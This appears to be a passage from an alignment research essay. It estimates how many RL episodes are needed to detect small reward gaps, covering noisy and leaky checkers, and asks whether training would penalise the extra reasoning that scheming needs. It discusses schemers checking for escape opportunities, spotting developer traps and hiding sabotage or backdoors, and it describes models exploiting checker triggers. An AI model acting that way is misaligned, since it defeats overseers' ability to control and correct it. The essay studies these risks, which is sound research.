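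Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The random updates apparently helped only when the prompt led the model to produce something like mathematical reasoning.

### Bias does not average out

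With no reward gap, the one-parameter model of training predicts random movement, up in half of runs and down in the other half. The wide spread between runs fits this prediction, but the average gain of nearly 14 points does not. Something in the training procedure or in the model being trained must favour one direction.

More episodes reduce the influence of chance but not of such a bias. Suppose the algorithm favours a detour as strongly as a reward gap of 0.1 percentage points would. If the detour lowers the reward by 0.05 points, training still makes it more common, and a longer run makes this outcome more certain. The sample-size formula therefore gives the smallest gap a run can detect only if the algorithm's own biases are smaller than that gap.

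GRPO has another bias that doesn't depend on clipping. *Rate or Fate?* analyses a model with a separate parameter for each method of solving a problem. In this model, training makes the most common correct method even more common, although all correct methods earn the same reward, because the update to each parameter is proportional to how often the model uses that method.

For example, suppose the model answers directly 60% of the time, takes a detour 20% of the time, and gives a wrong answer the remaining 20%, with direct answers and detours always correct. Training then pushes three times as hard towards direct answers as towards the detour. Even if 20% of direct answers failed and detours never did, the detour would at first lose ground to direct answers. This bias disappears as the wrong answers do, and any parameters the two approaches share would weaken it. An observer could still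 mistake its effect for training selecting against a habit that lowers reward.

### Checkers that make random errors

A faulty checker weakens every gap in pass rate by a known factor. Let TPR be the share of correct answers that it accepts (the true-positive rate) and FPR the share of incorrect answers that it accepts (the false-positive rate). A behaviour with pass rate p then earns an average reward of

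TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p) = FPR + Jp, where J = TPR − FPR

The constant FPR is the same for both behaviours and cancels, so the reward gap is J times the gap in pass rates. If the variance stays the same, the number of episodes needed grows as 1/J². A checker with a 10% error rate in each direction has a J of 0.8, so detection takes 56% more episodes. The table shows the effect on a one-point gap in pass rate when the pass rate is 50% and the behaviour appears in half of all episodes.

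| Errors in each direction | J | Episodes under the strict criterion | Probability of the right direction after 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 78,500 | 84% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 123,000 | 79% |
| 25% | 0.5 | 314,000 | 69% |
| 35% | 0.3 | 872,000 | 62% |
| 45% | 0.1 | 7.85 million | 54% |

Errors do more harm when the model nearly always succeeds, because they also add variance. At a pass rate of 95%, a 10% error rate in each direction raises the variance from 0.048 to 0.12, so detection takes about four times as many episodes rather than 1.56 times as many.

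Real checkers cover much of this range. Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted no incorrect ones. Its J is about 0.9, which raises the requirement by roughly a quarter. A language-model checker on the same benchmark rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of incorrect ones. Its J is about 0.5, which quadruples the requirement. With that checker, the strict limit for a run with as many episodes as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's would rise from 0.12 to 0.24 percentage points.

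*Rate or Fate?* tests the effect of J on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to write Python programs. Each run used 10,239 training problems, with eight answers per problem and two passes over the data, for a total of about 164,000 episodes. The team randomly flipped the checker's verdicts at different rates and trained five models for each setting. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems.

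| J | Incorrect answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

In the two settings with a J of 0.3, the reward variance at the initial accuracy is 0.04 if the checker's only errors are rejecting correct answers and 0.19 if its only errors are accepting incorrect ones. Detecting the same gap in pass rate therefore takes about five times as many episodes in the second setting, which may explain its smaller improvement.

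In this experiment, the reward gap between correct and incorrect answers is J. If a single tendency controlled correctness, a run of 164,000 episodes could detect a J of about 0.01 under the strict criterion. The smallest nonzero value tested was ten times as large, and it reduced accuracy to almost zero. The experiment therefore confirms that the sign of a large gap determines the direction of learning, but it doesn't show what happens near the detection limit.

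Other experiments with large gaps also show that models can tolerate a lot of random error. Gupta and Joshi report that a Qwen model reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the checker gave reversed verdicts on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. But a Llama model collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed verdicts, even though J was still 0.4, a value that should only have slowed learning.

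A misleading reward can still raise accuracy. Shao and colleagues selected problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and rewarded only that answer. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 24.1 points. They suspect that many of the wrong answers came from largely sound reasoning, and that the reward also taught the model to state its answer in a form the checker could parse.

### Does noise change only the speed?

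*Rate or Fate?* argues that random errors change how fast a model learns but not the accuracy it eventually reaches, provided J is positive. With a J of 0.5, training should take about twice as many steps to reach the same accuracy. This follows from equations for the average update, which ignore the randomness of sampling; the paper treats that randomness separately.

With a J of 0.5, training for twice as many steps moves the policy as far on average as training with a perfect checker would, but less reliably. Doubling the steps doubles the push and multiplies the noise by about 1.4, so the ratio of push to noise is only 71% of what a perfect checker would have given in the original number of steps. Restoring that ratio takes four times as many steps, with half the learning rate to keep the average movement the same.

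Checker quality hardly matters for the gap between correct and incorrect answers, because even a poor checker leaves a gap that a few hundred episodes can detect. But it matters a lot for a detour that lowers accuracy by one percentage point. After 10,000 episodes, the detour becomes more common in 16% of runs with a perfect checker and 31% of runs with a J of 0.5. Noise changed the outcome in the additional 15% of runs, and such early shifts can last until training ends.

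A penalty for moving away from a reference model can make the difference permanent. *Rate or Fate?* derives the point where reward and penalty balance, which depends on J. In the one-parameter model with a penalty coefficient of 0.001, a detour that loses 0.1 points falls from 25% of episodes to 11% with a perfect checker, but only to 17% with a J of 0.5, however long training runs. The paper's experiments had no such penalty and lasted 1,410 steps, and the paper leaves open where accuracy would have settled.

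### Test suites with permanent holes

If a real test suite misses a bug, it accepts the same faulty program every time, rather than erring at random on each answer. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied such errors in an experiment whose main analyses were preregistered before the data existed.

Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 250 programming tasks. One group of runs used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used about 105 additional tests per task instead. Each group had five runs of 400 steps, with the same random seeds. Zhang then used the additional tests to score all final models on 292 other tasks.

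Under the original tests, a faulty program that passes earns the same reward as a correct one, so the reward gap between them is zero. If nothing else favours either kind, the share of faulty programs among those rewarded should stay about the same. It went from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last, a change well within the uncertainty. In repeat runs with two other models, the share stayed flat for one and fell for the other. A run extended to 800 steps showed no growth in the share.

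Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the additional tests and found that only 48% were definitely wrong. Most of the others failed for reasons such as errors in the additional tests. The two groups therefore differed less than the raw failure counts imply.

The weaker tests raised the reward during training by 8.37 points but hardly affected what the models could do. Models trained with the better tests ended 0.20 points ahead (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). Zhang had decided in advance to tolerate an average loss if its upper bound stayed below 1.5 points, and the bound was 0.75.

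With five runs per group, however, the experiment could not reliably detect true differences of about 0.2 to 1.5 points. On the 47 test tasks whose original tests had known holes, the group with the better tests scored 1.6 points higher. Zhang looked for this difference only after seeing the data, five tasks accounted for 60% of it, and it did not clearly appear in the other two models.

The flat trend also doesn't rule out a small increase. The share of programs that were definitely wrong could have risen by up to about one percentage point over the run, from about 7%. Zhang also checked whether training raised the probability of faulty programs more than that of correct ones and found no difference above 0.001 to 0.0024 log units per token. Over a 100-token program, a difference just below those limits would still change the program's relative probability by 10% to 27%.

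### Smaller gaps in practice

Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic tasks in which Egashira and colleagues made the checker accept any answer containing a trigger, such as the word "python". Models learned to use the trigger, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a trigger worked only half the time, which halved the reward gap, its use did not spread. The damage depended on how much reward a trigger gained multiplied by how often the model used it at the start, and both quantities are also in the sample-size formula. But halving a large gap doesn't show how small a gap RL can detect, and the weaker trigger may have failed to spread because solving the problems earned more and more reward.

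DeepSeek's reward for language consistency is an example of a small added gap. In an ablation in the supplement to the *Nature* paper, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without this reward. Language consistency remained stable with the reward, while the model trained without it increasingly mixed languages. Mathematics scores were similar, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward.

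This gap was probably far above the detection limit. Even if only one answer in ten lost 0.1 reward because a tenth of its words were in another language, detecting the loss would take about 2,180 episodes, so five updates of 512 episodes would be enough.

The run without the language reward is harder to interpret. Mixing languages may have slightly improved correctness, which would fit the lower coding scores in the run where the language reward discouraged mixing. But the random-reward experiments show that a behavior can also become more common without receiving more reward, and comparing two training runs is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

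### A direct test

To test the detection limit directly, an experimenter would have to lower a known reward gap in steps until training no longer responds reliably. A suitable behaviour is the choice between two harmless opening phrases, which brief fine-tuning can set to 50% each. The experimenter would then use GRPO to train a small model on short arithmetic problems that it solves about half the time.

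The experimenter should create the gap by rejecting some correct answers at random. For a gap of one percentage point, the checker would mark as wrong 2% of the correct answers that contain one of the phrases. Adding a small bonus to the other phrase would not work, because GRPO's rescaling would magnify it. In a group of eight correct answers, a bonus of 0.001 would have almost as much effect as a bonus of 1.

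For each gap, half of the runs should penalise one phrase and half the other. Averaging the shifts away from the penalised phrase then cancels the effects of any natural difference in accuracy between the phrases and any bias the algorithm has towards one of them. Runs without a penalty would measure that bias and how much phrase use varies at random.

With 200 updates of 64 prompts and 8 answers each, every run would have 102,400 episodes. One standard error of the measured gap would be about 0.33 percentage points, which gives these predictions:

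| Gap (percentage points) | Push divided by noise | Runs expected to move the right way | Runs to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.0 | over 99.9% | 10 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 99.9% | 10 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 82% | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 62% | 100 |
| 0 | 0 | no preferred direction | 20 |

Detecting the smallest gap needs 100 runs because the average shift it causes is only 0.3 standard deviations of the differences between runs. All 160 runs would need 16.4 million episodes, about three times as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero used, but the model would be much smaller and its answers much shorter. The learning rate should be low enough that random movement changes the log-odds of the phrases by only about 0.2 over a run, so that both phrases remain common. Sampling 10,000 answers from each final model would measure the log-odds to within about 0.04.

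Another 20 runs at a gap of 0.3 points, each with four times as many episodes, would test the square-root rule. If the rule holds, the ratio of push to noise should double, and 96% of runs should move in the right direction. If the response to small gaps is much weaker than predicted, the network may be learning about the phrases separately for different kinds of problem. If training always favours the same phrase, whichever one the checker penalises, then bias rather than sampling noise limits how small a gap training can detect.

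## Can RL post-training detect the cost of the extra reasoning that scheming needs?

If deciding to scheme uses 0.1% of a model's computation, as Carlsmith estimates, no RL run with published settings comes close to detecting the resulting drop in reward. Under plausible assumptions, detecting it by the strict criterion takes about 1.5 billion episodes, 283 times as many as the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run had. But scheming might use much more computation, for example if the model keeps checking for chances to escape. A run the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's could detect the drop if scheming took up about 1.7% of the reasoning.

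### Carlsmith's speed argument

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) considers a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than people and understands that it is in training. He estimates a probability of about 25% that ordinary training methods would make it a schemer. One of his reasons for hoping that they wouldn't is that a schemer has to do extra reasoning.

Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of extra reasoning. The model has to work out that doing well in training now will serve a goal beyond the current episode, and decide to do well for that reason. It also has to check whether it can escape or take over, without falling for fake opportunities that developers set up as traps. The third kind is optional. The model may try to undermine human control while still in training, for instance by inserting backdoors into code, and then it has to hide what it did.

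Carlsmith's estimate covers only the decision to play along. He imagines a network of 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input, meaning steps that must happen one after another. If the decision takes at least ten steps, and the model starts working towards reward only afterwards, the decision uses about 0.1% of the computation that could have gone into earning reward. He calls this calculation initial and hazy. This share would be smaller if the model could do some of the reasoning in parallel with the task, or remember its conclusion instead of deriving it again for every input.

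Carlsmith weighs the extra reasoning that scheming needs against a possible advantage of schemers. They can have simpler goals, which take fewer parameters to store. He estimates that this frees at most 0.0001% of the parameters, and guesses that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning is larger. Both differences matter only if training has little slack, meaning that it optimises hard enough to respond to them. He doubts that it does, since the length of the scratchpad or when developers stop training could easily matter more.

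### From lost computation to lost reward

To apply the sample-size formula, we need to convert a loss of computation into a loss of reward. Suppose accuracy rises by a percentage points each time the amount of reasoning doubles, and scheming uses up a share f of the reasoning. The reward gap is then

gap = a × log₂(1/(1 − f)) ≈ 1.44 × a × f percentage points

where the approximation holds for small f. With 5 points per doubling and a loss of 0.1%, the gap is 0.0072 points, or one extra failure in about 13,900 answers.

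With an even split and σ = 0.5, detecting this gap takes 1.5 billion episodes under the strict criterion and 192 million under the lenient one. In a run of 5.3 million episodes, like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, the push against scheming would be 0.17 times the noise. Training would make scheming less common in 57% of such runs and more common in the rest.

### Slopes measured in 2025 and 2026

On many tests, each doubling of reasoning length adds roughly the same number of points to a model's score. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports this pattern on most tasks. The number of points per doubling varies widely from test to test.

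*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports one of the steepest increases in accuracy with output length. The model lets users set its reasoning effort, and raising the setting from 25 to 100 made outputs about 2.5 times as long and lifted average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, or about 7 points per doubling of length.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested six models with larger token budgets than published evaluations typically allow. On FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points, or 3.5 per doubling. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many fields, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points, or 1.9 per doubling. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, going from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only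 0.3 points. These figures are a rough guide to the value of longer reasoning, because a problem counted as solved if any of several submissions was correct, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems.

The estimates at the low end come from *ReasonLab* (2026), which tested four families of models on multiple-choice questions. Raising the reasoning budget from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens added between 0.48 and 2.10 points, or 0.16 to 0.70 per doubling. The models used only 7% to 20% of the larger budget on average, so the gain relative to the tokens they actually wrote may be higher.

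The table shows what each slope implies for a loss of 0.1% of the reasoning.

| Source of the slope | Points per doubling | Reward gap (points) | Episodes, strict criterion | Right direction in a run like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, eight benchmarks | 7.0 | 0.010 | 780 million | 59% |
| Assumption above | 5 | 0.0072 | 1.5 billion | 57% |
| McFadyen and colleagues, FrontierMath | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 3.1 billion | 55% |
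| McFadyen and colleagues, Humanity's Last Exam | 1.9 | 0.0027 | 10.6 billion | 53% |
| *ReasonLab* | 0.16 to 0.70 | 0.0002 to 0.0010 | 1.5 trillion to 77 billion | 50% to 51% |
| McFadyen and colleagues, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.3 | 0.0004 | 425 billion | 50% |

Even the steepest of these slopes only halves the requirement. A run the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's could detect a loss of 0.1% only if each doubling of the reasoning added 84 points.

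The slope also depends on how much reasoning the model already does. The UK AI Security Institute's post *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. If that means 25 percentage points, each doubling of tokens added about 7.5 points, far more than McFadyen and colleagues measured beyond 16 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro.

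Extra reasoning does not always help. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens on factual questions with almost no change in accuracy. More effort may even make results worse. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 terminal tasks at high effort but 73 at the next level up. They ran each task only once per level, so the drop may be due to chance.

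Sun and colleagues also found that higher effort raised accuracy partly through shortcuts. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol looked up the official solution in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at very high effort. The accuracy gained per doubling can therefore overstate how much the reasoning itself helps.

### What the conversion assumes

The conversion treats computation inside a forward pass (the single run of the network that produces one token) like written reasoning. Carlsmith's ten steps happen inside a forward pass, while the slopes above relate accuracy to the number of tokens. None of these experiments measured how much accuracy a model loses when it uses a thousandth of its serial steps for something else.

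This matters because a reasoning model runs thousands of forward passes per answer. Carlsmith mentions that GPT-4 supposedly has about 120 layers rather than 1,000. With ten steps per layer, such a network performs 1,200 serial steps per token, so ten steps are 0.83% of the total. If the model decided again at every token to play along, the gap at 5 points per doubling would be 0.06 points. Detecting it would take 22 million episodes, and a run like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's would push the model away from scheming 92% of the time.

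If the model instead decided once in an answer of 10,000 tokens and remembered the conclusion, it would lose less than a millionth of its computation, and detection would take about 2 quadrillion episodes. The number of episodes needed therefore depends far more on how often a schemer would have to repeat the decision than on the choice of slope.

A second assumption is that any computation used for scheming is unavailable for the task. This is plausible inside a forward pass, where the number of layers is fixed, but less so for written reasoning, because a model that writes ten tokens about scheming can usually write ten more about the problem. If the reward doesn't depend on length, the scheming tokens then lower it only when the response reaches the length limit. The conversion therefore probably overstates the reward gap for written reasoning.

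The calculation also assumes that lost reasoning lowers reward equally on every prompt, but it matters mostly on problems that the model can only just solve. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every effort level, Sun and colleagues found that the average number of model calls rose from 14.7 at low effort to 28.4 at very high effort, so losing 0.1% of the reasoning on such easy tasks would presumably make no difference. If the whole loss of reward falls on 1% of the prompts, detection takes 15 million episodes instead of 1.5 billion, provided that training can reduce scheming on those prompts separately.

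### Forms of scheming that cost more

The number of samples needed falls quickly as scheming takes up more of the model's reasoning. The table again assumes 5 points per doubling and an even split.

| Share of reasoning lost | Reward gap (points) | Episodes, strict criterion | Right direction in a run like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0007 | 151 billion | 51% |
| 0.1% | 0.0072 | 1.5 billion | 57% |
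| 1% | 0.072 | 14.9 million | 95% |
| 5% | 0.37 | 573,000 | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 0.76 | 136,000 | over 99.9% |

The cost of checking for chances to escape could plausibly reach the lower rows of the table. Carlsmith compares this checking to deciding when to start a coup in a surveillance state whose police constantly set traps. The model may need to repeat such checks, whereas it can more easily store the decision to play along. If it spends too much reasoning on them, training may penalise it for neglecting the task, but waiting too long to act gives people time to make AI systems safer. Those most worried about scheming tend to reply that a sophisticated model would easily tell real opportunities from traps, which would keep the cost small.

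Sabotage can lower reward far more than extra reasoning does, because it may make the agent fail tasks. Suppose an agent normally completes half of its tasks but deliberately fails in one episode out of a hundred. The gap between sabotaged and ordinary episodes is then 50 percentage points, and about 800 episodes are enough to detect it. If the graders overlook the sabotage, it lowers reward only through the reasoning needed to carry it out and hide it. Selection through reward is weakest against a schemer that avoids sabotage and behaves exactly like a reward-seeking model until a clear opportunity arises.

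Developers could also deliberately make the extra reasoning that scheming needs a greater disadvantage. Carlsmith suggests putting models under time pressure, limiting their computation, or forcing them to plan in writing that people can read. He cautions that such measures must not make the models much less capable.

A length penalty could make the extra reasoning easier to detect. Suppose all the answers in a GRPO group are correct and shorter ones earn slightly more. Their rewards then differ only because of length, and GRPO's rescaling magnifies those differences even if the penalty is small. If lengths vary with a standard deviation of 2,000 tokens, ten extra tokens of reasoning lower the return by 0.005 standard deviations, a drop that takes about 1.3 million such episodes to detect. This works only if the model writes its scheming down, because reasoning inside a forward pass adds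 no tokens.

### A model that always schemes

The estimates so far assume that the model does the extra reasoning in half of its episodes. If scheming is a stable trait, it is more likely to appear in nearly all episodes or nearly none. At a frequency of 99%, detecting a loss of 0.1% takes 38 billion episodes, compared with 1.5 billion at 50%. At 100%, no number of episodes is enough, because there are none without the extra reasoning to compare against.

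Even if a model schemed in every episode, training could shorten the scheming reasoning if its length varied. With an even split between episodes with and without scheming, the share of computation spent on scheming is either 0% or 0.1%, so its standard deviation is 0.05%. If the model always schemed and the standard deviation were 0.02%, training would need about 9.4 billion episodes to detect the effect on reward. Even then, it would favour shorter scheming before it favoured no scheming.

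### Small pushes and larger runs

Even if the extra reasoning lowers reward only slightly, training still pushes against scheming on average. Carlsmith raises the possibility that training could first produce a schemer, then gradually turn it into a model that simply seeks reward, because scheming makes it slower. This requires gradient descent, which adjusts the model's parameters, to respond strongly enough to speed.

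A reward gap of 0.0072 points is too small for a run like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's to select reliably against scheming. In the one-parameter model with a learning rate of 0.001, the gap alone would lower the frequency of scheming from 50% to 47.6%, while noise would typically move it to about 36% or 64%. If training also penalized moving away from a fixed reference model, with a coefficient of 0.001, the gap alone would lower the frequency no further than 48.2%, however long the run.

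Suppose a model has 100 unrelated habits that each waste 0.1% of its reasoning. In a typical run of this size, about 57 would become less common and 43 more common. The model would become slightly more efficient overall, but any particular habit could easily be one of the 43.

Together, the 100 habits would waste about 10% of the reasoning. If a single tendency to digress controlled them all, 136,000 episodes would be enough to detect that waste. Training might then remove the reasoning behind scheming along with the other digressions, even though it could never have detected the waste from scheming alone. This would happen only if the same parameters controlled all the habits, and a model that digresses less in general might still scheme.

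Larger runs would also help. A run with 100 times as many episodes as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's would push in the right direction 95% of the time. Reaching the strict criterion would take about 11 times the compute of the model's pretraining, if each answer took as much compute as before. We can't tell how close undisclosed runs come to this.

Longer reasoning can cancel the benefit of more episodes. If deciding to scheme takes a fixed number of steps per answer, doubling the length of the answer halves the share of reasoning lost, and detecting the resulting drop in reward then takes four times as many episodes. The drop is easier to detect when reward rises more steeply with reasoning, and AISI found that newer models gain more from additional computation than older ones do.

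### Does speed matter apart from reward?

Carlsmith describes two ways in which speed could influence training, and the sampling limit applies only to the first. In the "contributors to reward" frame, training selects only for reward, so it favours a faster model only if the speed increases its reward. In the "extra criteria" frame, gradient descent also has a built-in bias towards certain solutions, and may favour a faster model over a slower one even if both get exactly the same reward.

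Machine-learning researchers call such a tendency an inductive bias. Carlsmith compares it to scientists who sometimes prefer a simpler theory even though another fits the data better. He mentions a possible sign of such a bias in networks that make no errors on their training data but do poorly on new data, and then may improve on new data if training continues. Since the training errors were already at zero, something else may have favoured the later solution.

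Noise in the rewards does not limit a bias of this kind. If gradient descent consistently favoured faster computation, even slightly, the effect would add up over the run while the noise partly cancelled out. A critic can therefore accept all the numbers above and still hold that training would remove schemers because they are slower.

But the critic would need evidence that gradient descent has such a bias and that it is strong enough to matter. Showing that gradient descent has some inductive biases isn't enough, because they could also favour simpler goals, which might help schemers. In the experiments with random rewards, RL changed behaviour consistently without any reward gap, but mostly by reinforcing what the model already did often. If the model already schemed in most episodes, a bias like that would make scheming more common.

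### What follows if training cannot detect the cost

If the extra reasoning that scheming needs lowers reward too little for training to detect, the speed argument gives little reason to expect less scheming and no reason to expect more. People who thought scheming was 10% or 40% likely before considering the argument should stay near those estimates. Carlsmith likewise writes that if noise hides these differences, the conclusion depends on one's prior.

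Carlsmith's own prior rests partly on a counting argument. Many different long-term goals would give a model a reason to do well in training and gain power later, while the goals of models that do well without scheming are much more specific. From this, he concludes only that scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to expect training to select against it. He doesn't conclude that training picks a goal at random, because it may favour one class of models over another.

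Carlsmith illustrates how selection could overcome the larger number of schemer-like goals by supposing, with a made-up ratio, that there are 2¹⁰⁰ of them for each goal that isn't schemer-like. If each step of gradient descent at least halves the set of remaining goals, 100 extra steps are enough to offset this ratio. The result depends heavily on how strongly each step selects. Halving the set corresponds to one bit of information. By the measure used for the bandit limits, all 5.3 million episodes of a run like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's together supply on average about 0.02 bits of evidence that a gap of 0.0072 points exists. Selection strong enough for Carlsmith's example would have to come from larger differences in reward or from an inductive bias.

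When reward doesn't distinguish two policies, the one that RL produces can depend on the model's earlier inclinations. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) found that RL amplified scheming in a model that already leaned towards it, even though the reward did not favour scheming. RL mostly had no such effect on a control model.
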